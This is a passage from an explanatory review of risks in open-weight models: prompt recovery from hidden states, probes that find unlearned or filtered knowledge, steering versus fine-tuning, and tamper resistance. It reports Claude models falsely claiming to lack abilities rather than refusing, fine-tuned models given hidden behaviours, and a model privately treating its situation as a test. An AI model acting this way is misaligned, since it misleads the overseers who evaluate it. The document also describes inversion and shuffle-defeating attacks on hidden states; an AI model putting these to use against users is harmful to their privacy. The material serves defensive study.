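Słowikowski and Majewski (July 2026) found in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* that an attacker with the model's weights can tell whether a reconstruction is correct without having the original text. After choosing a token, the attacker runs it through the model and measures how far the result is from the leaked hidden state. For a correct token, the difference is close to rounding error. A wrong token makes the difference jump, and it keeps growing because every later state depends on that token. By the end of a ten-token prompt, the difference was about ten orders of magnitude larger for incorrect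 reconstructions than for correct ones.

Słowikowski and Majewski also work from left to right, but they search among continuous embeddings and choose a real token only at the end of each search. With standard settings, their method exactly recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts given to GPT-2 Small. Doubling the number of search steps and testing up to 10,000 candidate tokens instead of 2,000 raised this to 97.5%.

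Most of the errors involved very common tokens such as "the", "and" and the comma. These have many close neighbours among the embeddings, so a slightly inaccurate search can pick the wrong token. Names, numbers and technical terms are more isolated, and the attack almost never missed them. The researchers suggest that random passwords may be easier to recover than ordinary sentences. An attacker who misses only a few short words has probably learned what they wanted to know.

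The study covers one small model, English prompts of ten tokens and attackers who have the weights, and it tests no defences. On the same 100 prompts, SIPIT recovered all of them at 0.65 seconds per token, while the new method's most accurate settings recovered 96% at about 31 seconds per token. The new method's trouble with common words therefore seems to come from its search, since the hidden states contained enough information to recover those words.

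### Whose text is at risk

The company that runs an ordinary chatbot does not need these attacks to read users' text. *Ask in the Crowd* (2026) points out that users of hosted models already send the company their exact prompts.

In split inference, which some developers offer as a privacy measure, the user's device runs the first few layers of the model and sends the hidden states, rather than the text, to a server that runs the remaining layers. But the server often has all the model's weights, and *What Does the Server See?* (2026) describes how it can reconstruct the prompt from the hidden states while still following the procedure. *Inverting the Hidden* (2026) extends this kind of attack to models that accept images as well as text.

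Other systems spread a model's layers across computers owned by different people, so that together they can run a model too large for any one of them. Luo, Yu and Xiao (2025), in *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks*, tested three attacks by participants in such a group. Two reconstructed prompts with over 90% accuracy. In the third, the attacker had only a limited number of queries and no additional data, and accuracy was still typically above 50%.

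These percentages depend heavily on the text. *LLM-Attack Suite* (2026) reports that a single attack on a split GPT-2 model recovered every token in a set of clinical notes written from templates, but only about 65% of the tokens in code and 63% in Wikipedia articles. A simple baseline recovered between 3% and 20%. Standard forms, which are common in medicine, may therefore be particularly exposed.

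Hidden states saved in a company's logs, or in a dataset it shares with researchers, are also at risk. An intruder with the weights could apply the same guess-and-compare method to a key-value cache, so OpenAI's practice of storing tensors instead of tokens is weak protection by itself. The encryption and the secrecy of the weights matter more.

Nikolaou and colleagues argue that companies that store or transmit hidden states should have the same data-protection duties as if they held the prompts. In 2024, Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued that a model's weights are not personal data, but Nikolaou and colleagues point out that this argument concerned traces of training data in the weights, not hidden states computed from a user's prompt. Treating hidden states like plain text is reasonable for a company that has the weights, but less clearly so for one that holds a single hidden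 state, or states from a model it cannot query.

### Do noise and quantisation help?

A defender can add random noise to the hidden states so that the attacker's guesses no longer match. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that SIPIT still works if the noise moves a hidden state by less than half the distance between the two closest candidates, because the correct token is still the nearest one. More noise could stop the attack, but it could also make the model's output worse, because the rest of the model has to work with the same noisy hidden states.

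Quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, changes the hidden states slightly but does little to protect privacy. SIPIT's perfect results on Llama 3.1 8B came from a model with 4-bit weights, where the smallest distance between final hidden states was 2.28, compared with 1.27 at full precision. Dong and colleagues found that 4-bit quantisation lowered their translator's token F1 only from 88.8 to 88.6.

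Some privacy schemes, such as the one described in *PermLLM* (2024), shuffle the numbers in each hidden state before another party sees them. *PermLLM* argues that the chance of guessing the correct order is negligible, but Thomas and colleagues found that an attacker doesn't need to guess it. The attacker sorts the numbers in both the leaked state and each candidate before comparing them, since lists such as (3, 1, 2) and (2, 3, 1) become identical when sorted. If the scheme has also shuffled the tokens' positions, the attacker compares each candidate with all the remaining states. This recovered between 97.6% and 99.9% of prompts exactly.

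Thomas and colleagues conclude that PermLLM and two similar schemes are insecure. For PermLLM, that conclusion depends on who sees the shuffled states. Its designers write that the scheme reveals these states to the user, who already knows the prompt, and not to the model provider.

Combining shuffling with noise was more promising. The table shows the results for Gemma 2 2B. Similarity measures overlapping word sequences, where 1 means identical text, and the last column compares the model's score on a general benchmark with the unmodified model's score.

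| Change | Similarity, unshuffled | Similarity, numbers and positions shuffled | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Noise of 0.01 in the embeddings | 0.93 | 0.07 | 101.4% |
| Noise of 0.1 in the embeddings | 0.91 | 0.01 | 5.8% |
| A random embedding before the prompt | 0.93 | 0.19 | 102.9% |
| 8-bit quantisation | 0.89 | 0.73 | 97.6% |
| 4-bit quantisation | 0.88 | 0.71 | 92.2% |

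Scores slightly above 100% are within the benchmark's normal variation. Shuffling with noise of 0.01 appears to hide the text without lowering the benchmark score. But the shuffling schemes also looked safe until someone designed an attack for them, and Thomas and colleagues warn that a better attack might defeat the noisy version too.

Dong and colleagues tested four defences on Llama 3 8B against their translator. Besides quantisation, they tried noise in the embeddings, dropout (setting a random share of the numbers to zero) and differential privacy, which adds noise according to a formal privacy guarantee. None gave good protection while leaving the model useful:

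- Noise of 0.01 in the embeddings lowered the model's accuracy on a multiple-choice test from 65% to under 40% and barely affected the attack. Gemma had tolerated the same amount. Noise of 0.05 stopped the attack but reduced the model to guessing.
- Dropout of 70% or more also reduced the model to guessing. The reconstructions still resembled the originals in meaning.
- Differential privacy either left the attack equally effective or made the model nearly useless, depending on the amount of noise.

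Their attack that uses the weights was more fragile and recovered nothing meaningful even at the lowest level of differential-privacy noise they tested. Someone who tested only that attack could easily have concluded that the defence worked. *LLM-Attack Suite* reports a related problem with mixing the hidden states through a fixed random projection, which blocked an attacker who did not know about the projection but also largely prevented the model from learning anything useful.

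Another defence is to withhold some of the hidden states. *Cascade* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) divides a prompt's tokens among several machines so that none of them has every position. If one machine has only the states for tokens 3, 5 and 10, whoever runs it has to guess the first three tokens together. With Gemma's vocabulary of 256,000, that means up to 256,000³ combinations, or about 17 million billion. The search can become impractical even though each state is still unique. Cascade is up to 100 times faster than cryptographic methods but lacks their guarantees, and operators who pooled their machines' states could again check one token at a time.

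Cryptographic methods let a server compute on data it cannot read, but they are thousands of times slower than running a model normally. For now, Dong and colleagues recommend confidential computing, in which the processor keeps a program's memory encrypted so that even the machine's operator can't read it. Some AMD processors and Nvidia's H100 already support this.

### Running the model on one's own machine

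Public weights help an attacker test guesses and produce training data, but they also let a user run the model entirely on their own computer. The prompt, hidden states and cache then stay there, so no provider or auditor receives anything to invert. An intruder who broke into the computer could usually read the prompt directly.

Physical access is a partial exception. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) describes an attack that estimates a hidden state from the electromagnetic signals of a device running Llama 3.2 1B, then uses a trained translator to reconstruct the meaning of the prompt. Because the weights are public, the researchers could generate 2.68 million training examples by running prompts through their own copy. An attacker would have to measure signals from the device itself, so the threat is much narrower than that posed by a server that receives every user's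 hidden states.

Several ordinary computers can now run a very large model together. *Cascadia* (2026), which is unrelated to Cascade, describes running a model with 975 billion weights on eleven PCs. With 88 requests at once, they generated about 60 tokens per second in total. A law firm or hospital that owned all eleven PCs could keep its hidden states on its own network. If eleven different people owned them, they would receive hidden states from one another's prompts and could try to recover the prompts from them.

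## Can a probe find knowledge that developers tried to keep out of a model?

A probe can sometimes find traces of knowledge that developers tried to keep out of a model, but the traces are usually much less useful than the knowledge itself. How much a probe can find depends on the developer's method. Many developers let a model learn about a dangerous subject and then train it to decline questions on that subject. Some try to remove the knowledge after training, which researchers call unlearning. Developers can also filter the subject out of the training data.

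### Knowledge that a model withholds

A model that refuses or answers wrongly may still have the knowledge. In a study summarised on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, researchers gave Claude models harmful versions of tasks that the models could otherwise perform. The models sometimes claimed to lack the ability instead of refusing.

Reading a model's internals can help an outsider discover what its outputs do not reveal. Shone and Dunlap (2026) did this with individual neurons in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme. A neuron is one of the numbers in the expanded list inside an MLP. When active, it adds a fixed vector to the hidden state, so researchers can examine both what activates it and what it adds.

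Shone and Dunlap gave an AI auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, a set of fine-tuned models without telling it what the training had taught them. Of these models, 58 had a hidden behaviour, such as hinting at a secret word without ever saying it. According to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research, the auditor identified the behaviour in 40% of its attempts when it could see only the models' outputs. This rose to 61% when it had a tool for steering the models, and to 75% when it had neuron readings as well. The researchers could score the auditor because they knew the right answers, which nobody would have for a model whose secrets are unknown.

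### Knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove

Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, edited the weights of open-weight models such as GPT-J to delete single facts, then tried to read the facts back from the hidden states. They used the logit lens, which needs no labelled examples. It multiplies a hidden state from an earlier layer by W, the matrix that a model normally applies only to its final hidden state, to show which tokens would score highest if the model stopped at that layer.

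Patil and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the deleted answer was among 20 candidates. They chose this looser standard because an attacker can often try several answers, as with a password, or act on all of them at once. They recovered 38% of the deleted facts, in some cases from models that no longer gave the right answer any probability in their output. The answer still formed in the middle layers, and the edit suppressed it only in later layers. Extending the deletion to the middle layers cut the success rate to 2.4%, but this defence did worse against kinds of attack it was not designed to resist.

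Shone and Dunlap's study suggests that the problem remained in 2026. They examined 23 public models from which other researchers had tried to remove cybersecurity knowledge through unlearning. The usual test for these models is WMDP-cyber, a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions that the model answers with a letter from A to D. Some of the models scored close to 25%, the expected score from guessing. Shone and Dunlap then left out the letters and compared the probabilities that each model gave to the full text of the four answers. 新智元 reports that 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

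Calculating these probabilities requires only the log-probabilities of the tokens in each answer, not a probe or hidden states. Few commercial APIs would provide these log-probabilities for text that the customer chooses. The other nine models may have lost the knowledge, or the unlearning may have hidden it from this test too.

Judging from the neurons, unlearning seems to hide knowledge in two ways. Some methods seem to work like a backdoor, with text about cybersecurity as the trigger that disrupts the model's internal computation. These include the methods that looked most successful on the standard test. Others leave the computation mostly intact and suppress the answer shortly before the output, much as Patil and colleagues had found with weight editing. Reversing a small part of the internal change brought many answers back. In models treated with two of the methods, the right answer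 ranked first 32% to 47% of the time before the reversal and 72% to 84% of the time after it. Shone and Dunlap conclude that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

Purely behavioural tests support the same conclusion. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes a controlled study in which models appeared to have forgotten information until the researchers changed the questions and chose prompts more strategically. 新智元 also describes a 2024 experiment in which Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger fine-tuned models on some of the facts that unlearning should have removed, then tested them on others. Accuracy recovered to 88% of its original level, even though the models could not have inferred the tested facts from those used in fine-tuning.

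### Why removal is hard

Different pieces of knowledge share the same parts of a model. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds "John" to the output both when a prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. Deleting this neuron to make the model worse at cybersecurity would also affect its knowledge of the Bible.

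*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) studies the same difficulty in small artificial models that report which attributes an input has. In some of these models, attributes A and B occupy opposite directions along a single axis. Removing the axis would remove both, so this method can't be used to remove B from a model that must keep reporting A. The paper also sets a useful standard for claims that a feature has survived. The recovered detector must respond to inputs that contain B and not to those that don't, so making the output for B larger again is not enough.

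Filtering the training data is an attractive alternative to removing knowledge later because unlearning fails after a few steps of fine-tuning, as *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) points out. But Anthropic warns that certain dual-use abilities may overlap so much with general knowledge that no method, including filtering, could remove them and leave that knowledge intact.

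### A genome model that never saw certain viruses

The most detailed test of whether a probe can recover filtered knowledge comes from biology. Evo 2 is an open-weight model that works like a language model but predicts the next letter of DNA instead of the next word. To reduce the risk of misuse, its developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes (including humans, other animals and plants) out of its training data. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested how well this worked against someone who has the weights. They used the 7-billion-weight version of Evo 2 and built a set of evaluations called BioRiskEval.

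In one evaluation, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Evo 2 on some of the excluded viruses and tested it on others. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a sequence better. After only 50 training steps, which took 0.72 hours on one graphics processor, the model predicted an unseen species closely related to the ones used for fine-tuning about as well as it predicted harmless DNA from its original training data. More distant relatives were much harder to predict. In one family of viruses, perplexity fell by about 20% after 1,000 steps but stayed above the level for harmless DNA. In another, it did not fall significantly even after 2,000 steps.

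The other two evaluations compare predictions with published laboratory measurements. For the effects of mutations, the score is a rank correlation, where 1 means the model ranks the mutations in the measured order and 0 means its ranking is unrelated to the measurements. Wei and colleagues ignored the sign, so a perfectly reversed ranking would also score 1. For virulence, they used an ordinary correlation, which measures how closely the predictions and measurements fit a straight line.

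They predicted the mutations' effects in two ways. The first, which requires no measurements, used the probability that Evo 2 gives to each mutated sequence, on the assumption that less probable sequences tend to work less well. For the second, they trained a linear probe on the hidden states and the measured effects of some of the mutations. They predicted virulence only with probes.

| Method | Measurements used | Mutation effects | Virulence |
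|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2's probabilities, before fine-tuning | None | 0.034 | Not tested |
| Evo 2's probabilities, after fine-tuning | None | 0.164 | Not tested |
| Probe on unmodified Evo 2 | 7,000 mutations, or 37 virulence records | 0.151 to 0.159 | 0.46 |
| Probe on fine-tuned Evo 2 | Same as above | Nearly unchanged | About 0.48 |
| Probe on Llama 3.1 8B | Same as above | About 0.10 | About 0.26 |

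Fine-tuning for 2,000 steps took 28.9 hours of GPU time and raised the first score from 0.034 to 0.164. The probe on the unmodified model almost matched the fine-tuned score, though on a slightly different test set. Fine-tuning did little to improve the probe's results. On virulence, the probe did only about 5% better on the best fine-tuned version than on the original.

Wei and colleagues conclude that Evo 2 probably acquired harmful knowledge during training despite the filter. The probe results show that a model's hidden states can still be useful for predictions about sequences left out of its training data, but it is much less certain that the model had acquired specific knowledge of the excluded viruses.

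### How much of the score comes from Evo 2?

The most important check is the comparison with Llama 3.1 8B in the bottom row of the table. Llama is a model of ordinary text, and Wei and colleagues chose it partly because it has the same number of layers and width as Evo 2. Evo 2's probe scored 52.8% higher than Llama's on mutation effects and 77% higher on virulence, so Llama's scores were about 0.10 (0.159 / 1.528) and 0.26 (0.46 / 1.77).

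A model not trained on genomes reached about 65% of Evo 2's score on mutations and 57% on virulence, so much of the signal must come from something simpler than knowledge of biology. Any model that reads a sequence has hidden states that reflect the sequence's length, mix of letters and similarity to other sequences, and a probe with the right measurements can use these features.

Closely related strains have similar genomes and may well have similar virulence, so a probe could do well by recognising that a test strain resembles one it was fitted on. Wei and colleagues split the strains at random, so close relatives could appear in both the training and test sets. They discuss a related criticism of other genetic predictions and argue that it does not directly apply to their work, because they predict a continuous quantity from whole viral genomes. But the probe could still be relying on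 similarity between strains. A test on strains only distantly related to the training strains would be more convincing.

The gap between the two models still suggests that training on genomes adds something. Evo 2 was trained on DNA from many other organisms, and general patterns in that DNA may carry over to viruses that were not in its training data. Wei and colleagues do not report results for a copy of Evo 2 with random weights, or for a simple model that counts letters or short strings in each sequence. Both controls would help to show how much the training adds.

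They also compare Evo 2 with ESM 2, a protein model whose developers did not filter out these viruses, and find that the probe on Evo 2 performs about as well. But they scored ESM 2 from its own probabilities, without any laboratory measurements, while the probe on Evo 2 had 5,600 measurements for training and another 1,400 for validation. A fair comparison would train a probe on ESM 2 too. The same difference affects the comparison with fine-tuning, which used many more viral sequences but no measurements of what their mutations do.

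### Choosing the layer

A probe can read any layer, and some layers give better results than others. If someone tries every layer on the test set and reports the best score, that score will be somewhat too high, because it is usually due partly to luck.

For mutation effects, Wei and colleagues avoided this problem. They chose the layer by either the error on the training examples or the correlation on the 1,400 validation examples, then tested the probe on 148,505 other mutations. The choice of rule hardly affected the score, which was 0.151 with the first and 0.159 with the second. One passage in the appendix gives different sizes for the training and test sets, but the main text and the detailed list of datasets agree.

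The virulence result is less secure. The dataset had only 369 records, 37 for training and 332 for testing, and the paper describes no validation set. The score of 0.46 comes from the layer that scored highest on the test records. Performance varied between layers and collapsed after layer 28, where the hidden states become extremely large. Llama's score also comes from its best layer, so the comparison between the models is reasonably even, but an attacker would have to choose a layer without seeing the test results. With 332 test records, chance alone typically shifts a correlation of this size by about 0.04, and a different set of 37 training records could shift it further.

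All of these correlations are modest, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge. If the measured values roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.159 means that the probe correctly picks which of two mutations has the higher value about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and about 53% for the probe on Llama. For virulence, 0.46 corresponds to about 65%, and Llama's 0.26 to about 58%. The study also covers only one filtered model, and its virulence records all come from influenza A.

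### Information that a model contains but doesn't use

Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different prompts almost certainly give different final hidden states. In principle, a hidden state therefore contains everything that anyone could work out from the prompt. A powerful enough probe with enough labelled examples could learn to work out this information itself, so its success would reveal little about the language model.

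Researchers use linear probes partly to limit how much the probe itself can learn. A linear probe only computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, so if it succeeds, the model has probably stored the information in a form that is easy to extract. But even a linear probe can learn too much when it has more weights than examples. Evo 2's hidden states have 4,096 numbers, so a probe trained on only 37 examples can normally match any set of labels exactly, including random ones. Only its accuracy on new examples can show whether it has found a real pattern.

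A control task tests how much a probe can learn by itself. The researcher keeps the inputs but replaces the real labels with arbitrary ones, such as a random category for each word in the vocabulary. The language model could not have learned these categories in training, so if the probe does almost as well on them as on the real labels, it is probably memorising. The difference between the two scores is called selectivity. Wei and colleagues' comparison with Llama addresses a different question, because it keeps the labels and changes the model.

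Even a selective probe shows only a correlation. A model might represent whether a text mentions a European city without that information affecting the next token. To find out whether it does, a researcher has to change the hidden state and see whether the output changes. Shone and Dunlap did this for 18 facts by switching off neurons that seemed to contribute to them. For 15 of the facts, 新智元 reports, the model got the answer wrong only after they switched off between 44 and 273 neurons. When they removed the neurons involved in naming Gabriel García Márquez as the author of *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named another Latin American writer, Jorge Luis Borges, which shows that those neurons helped produce the original answer.

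Nobody has done a similar test with the probe on Evo 2. The unmodified model's own probabilities had a correlation of 0.034, so they reflected little of whatever the probe found. Fine-tuning raised this figure, while the probe's score stayed almost the same. Perhaps fine-tuning taught the model to use information already in its hidden states, but it could also have taught the model something new that the probe could not use.

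### A score instead of instructions

A high score from a probe trained to detect European cities means that the text probably mentions one, but the probe can't name the city or write a sentence about it. It also can't detect anything it wasn't trained to detect.

With BioRiskEval, the person using the probe has to supply both the sequences and the laboratory measurements. These measurements already contain much of the dangerous information, and the probe extends them to similar cases. Someone could use the probe's scores to choose among sequences they already have, but not to learn how to design a new one or produce anything in a laboratory. The WMDP-cyber result has a similar limit, because the model ranks four answers that come with each question.

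Some readout methods return words. The logit lens gives a list of likely tokens, which can reveal a name or a place. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that produces written descriptions by training two copies of a language model together. One copy learns to turn a hidden state into a description, and the other learns to reconstruct the hidden state from that description. Both receive a higher reward when the reconstruction is closer to the original. The method needs no labels, and the researchers have released trained versions for popular open models.

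These descriptions can reveal things that a model does not state. In pre-release tests of Claude Opus 4.6, they showed that the model sometimes treated its situation as a test without saying so. They can also reveal traits of a user, such as gender or occupation, that the text only implies. However, the training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than true statements, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods.

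A probe could plausibly reveal a short fact that a model withholds. It is much less suited to extracting a long procedure. A model works out a long answer token by token as it writes, so no single hidden state is likely to contain all of it, and someone who wants the whole procedure needs the model to write it.

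## How does reading a downloaded model differ from fine-tuning or editing it?

Reading a downloaded model gives a person information about it, while fine-tuning or editing it produces a different model that they can keep, use and share. Steering falls in between because it changes what the model writes, but only while someone is adding the steering vector.

### Four operations in one notation

Let θ stand for all of a model's weights, x for the input text and h(x) for a hidden state.

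**Probing** computes g(h(x)), where g can be as simple as w·h + b. It leaves θ and the output probabilities unchanged.

**Steering** replaces the hidden state h(x) with h(x) + αv, where v is a direction and α sets the strength. A popular way to find v, which Barez and colleagues describe, is to subtract the average hidden state for one group of texts from the average for another. MacDiarmid and colleagues used this method to build their sleeper-agent detector.

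**Fine-tuning** changes the model's weights from θ to θ + Δ. Training finds Δ through many small adjustments that reduce the model's errors on a set of examples. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a version that uses fewer computing resources by limiting the change in each matrix to the product of two much smaller matrices.

**Weight editing** also replaces θ with θ + Δ, but it calculates Δ directly from the desired change and usually alters only a few matrices.

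The toy model from the section on closed APIs shows the difference. For prompt 1, its hidden state is (3, 1), and the logits are 6 for "Paris", 4 for "Lyon", 2 for "the" and 2 for "a". A probe with w = (1, −1) and b = 0 returns a score of 2 and doesn't change the logits. Steering with the vector (−2, 2) changes the hidden state to (1, 3) and the logits to 2, 4, 6 and −2, so "the" becomes the most likely token. No steering vector could make "Lyon" the single most likely token, because its logit is always halfway between those of "Paris" and "the".

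An editor can get round this by changing the weights. Replacing the row for "Lyon", (1, 1), with (2.6, 0.2) raises its logit for prompt 1 from 4 to 8, ahead of "Paris". Its logit for prompt 2 stays at 3. But its logit for prompt 3 rises from 5 to 13, so "Lyon" overtakes "Paris" there too, which the editor may not have wanted.

ROME (2022), one of the best-known early editing methods, makes a similar change to a matrix inside an MLP. It calculates the change so that the model gives a new answer about one subject while its answers about others change as little as possible. MEMIT (2023) extends the approach to thousands of facts and spreads the changes over several layers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists unsolved problems with editing, which include unintended effects on related beliefs and edits that don't carry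 over reliably to new situations.

The table compares the four operations.

| | Probing | Steering | Fine-tuning | Weight editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Nothing in the model | Hidden states during a run | Some or all of the weights | Selected weights |
| What the user gets | A score or label | Different output | A new model | A model with an altered fact or behaviour |
| Data needed | Labelled texts | Two contrasting sets of texts, or a training set | Anything from a few examples to many millions of tokens | A description of each change, often with ordinary text to limit side effects |
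| Computing needed | One run per text and a small regression | Little, unless someone trains the vector | From minutes on one processor to millions of dollars | Usually much less than fine-tuning |
| Does the result last? | The user can save and share the probe, but the model stays the same | Only while someone adds the vector, which they can save and share | Yes, and others can copy the new weights | Yes, and others can copy the new weights |
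| Who could be harmed | People whose hidden states someone else has obtained | People affected by the output | Anyone affected by the new model, wherever copies spread | People misled by a copy that they take for the original |

### How close steering comes to changing the weights

The line between steering and changing the weights is thinner than the table suggests. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, start from the basic step inside a layer, which multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix W and adds a fixed list b, called the bias. With changes to both, the step becomes:

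new h = (W + ΔW)·h + (b + Δb)

Fine-tuning a layer can change both its weight matrix W and its bias b, though LoRA normally changes only W. Adding a steering vector to the layer's output has exactly the same effect as changing b. The main mathematical difference is that changing W adds a term, ΔW·h, that depends on the layer's input h, whereas a steering vector shifts every hidden state in the same direction.

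The methods also differ greatly in how many numbers they set. The last matrix in each of Llama 3 8B's MLPs turns 14,336 numbers into 4,096, so changing it completely means setting about 58.7 million numbers. LoRA with a typical rank of 8 sets 147,456 for the same matrix, and a steering vector sets 4,096.

Xu and colleagues compared steering, LoRA and fine-tuning a single layer on two open-weight models with 7 and 9 billion weights. They measured how strongly each model preferred a target answer to its opposite, and how likely it was to give a usable answer of either kind. With all three methods, the preference at first grew roughly in proportion to the strength of the change, then levelled off. The chance of a usable answer was highest when the change was close to zero and fell as the change grew. They suggest that a strong push in any direction takes the hidden states outside the range that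 the rest of the model learned to handle.

Trained steering can be nearly as accurate as full fine-tuning. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, trained small modules that calculate a different steering vector for each hidden state. On average, the steered models came within 0.2% to 0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning. The modules had only 0.04% as many trainable parameters as the model, which would be about 3 million for Llama 3 8B.

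Adila and colleagues also show that fine-tuning and steering aren't interchangeable. A layer's output is roughly x + F(x), where x is the layer's input and F(x) is what the MLP adds. In their simplest example, fine-tuning the MLP's last matrix can change the output to x + αF(x), which scales only F(x). Steering after the layer can change it to β(x + F(x)), which scales both parts by the same amount. Only a combination of the two methods can scale each part separately. In their experiments, training both together improved results by up to 3.8% over either method alone.

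These modules mainly reduce how much someone has to store and adjust. Training them still requires examples and many runs through the model, so trained steering is closer in effort to fine-tuning than to adding an average difference.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing its gpt-oss open-weight models in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, to find out how dangerous somebody else could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the assumed adversary as a technically skilled group with good training software and a computing budget of, for example, over $1 million. This group could collect specialised data but couldn't train a comparable model from scratch.

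The researchers used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better answers. They trained one version for biology, with access to a web browser, and another for cybersecurity, on 264 hacking puzzles. They then compared both with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with other companies' open-weight models.

On four internal biology evaluations, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one and scored lower on the other three. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528, an open-weight model that also had a browser. The improvement in biology came partly from greater ability and partly from the model answering questions it had previously refused.

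Fine-tuning improved cybersecurity performance much less. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. No model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Many failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management, that the original training was already meant to correct.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed these tests and concluded that the model did not reach "High" capability in either area. In biology, "High" means a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI also found that another open-weight model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss-120b's scores on most of the biology evaluations.

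OpenAI was judging its own product, but the test was much more demanding than checking how often the released model refuses a request. The result could still be too low, because Wallace and colleagues had limited training data and used fairly simple tools. The comparison with other open-weight models is probably off in the other direction, because the researchers fine-tuned only gpt-oss and so may have overestimated how much it added to what was already available. They also warn that a series of releases could add a lot in total even if each one adds very little.

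According to Casper and colleagues, as of March 2026 gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported this kind of test before release. They also point out that a release is hard to undo. When outside testers found problems with an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It can't do this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading over 3 million times a month.

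### Training a model to resist changes

Some researchers have tried to make open weights harder to misuse by training a model to withstand later fine-tuning. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced one such method, TAR. During training, TAR simulates attempts to fine-tune the model and adjusts the weights so that those attempts make little progress. The paper assumes an attacker who might run 500 training steps but wouldn't use a large fraction of the compute needed to train the original model.

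TAR was tested on Llama 3 8B against up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions, where guessing would score 25%. RMU is an earlier unlearning method.

| Method | General knowledge | Biosecurity questions, before fine-tuning | Biosecurity questions, average after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
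| TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

TAR held up much better than RMU, but the model's general knowledge score fell by over 12 percentage points. Tamirisa and colleagues also found that TAR was less reliable against some kinds of fine-tuning not used during training.

Casper and colleagues note that papers introducing tamper-resistant defences often report resistance to thousands of training examples or more, but that the best methods have lasted only several hundred steps when other researchers tested them. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, including one trained with TAR, and found that the safeguards did not persist in any of them. Tamper-resistant training may make misuse harder, but a developer can't rely on it to keep a released model's safeguards in place.

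### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

Filtering the training data has held up better. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on all the data and the others on versions without most of the text on dual-use biology. In the strictest version, software removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8.4% of the main dataset. A more precise version also used a small model to review flagged documents in the last stage of training. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

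The researchers tested the models' knowledge with questions from the biology part of WMDP. A model can get 46% of these right just by always choosing the longest answer, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a second version in which the model never saw the choices together. The filtered models scored about as well as guessing on that version, and as well as the unfiltered model on tests of unrelated knowledge.

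O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on related scientific text, using up to 305 million tokens and 10,000 steps. The filtered models were still substantially resistant and withstood over ten times as much fine-tuning as the best earlier defences. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not bring the knowledge back, although it quickly undid the unlearning methods used for comparison.

Even 10,000 steps is not many. The four fine-tuning runs took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and an attacker who can do that much training can probably do more. O'Brien and colleagues think finding good data may be the bigger obstacle. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, so an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find experts to help. No one has measured how the quality of such data affects the result.

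Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. The filtered models did well when given a passage containing the answer. This weakness may matter less than it seems, because someone who can find the passage can also read it, though a model might still help them understand it or combine it with other sources.

OpenAI got a different result with gpt-oss. Besides filtering out harmful material, it had cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. After similar additional training, the two models did about equally well on biology. This shows that a modest reduction in data may achieve nothing. It doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because a model trained on half the available biology text has still been trained on a great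 deal of it.

O'Brien and colleagues' models were also fairly weak. The researchers stopped training them soon after the unfiltered model reached 50% on the WMDP biology questions, and did not train them to follow instructions. It is unclear whether filtering would work as well in a much more capable model.

### Filtering in protein models

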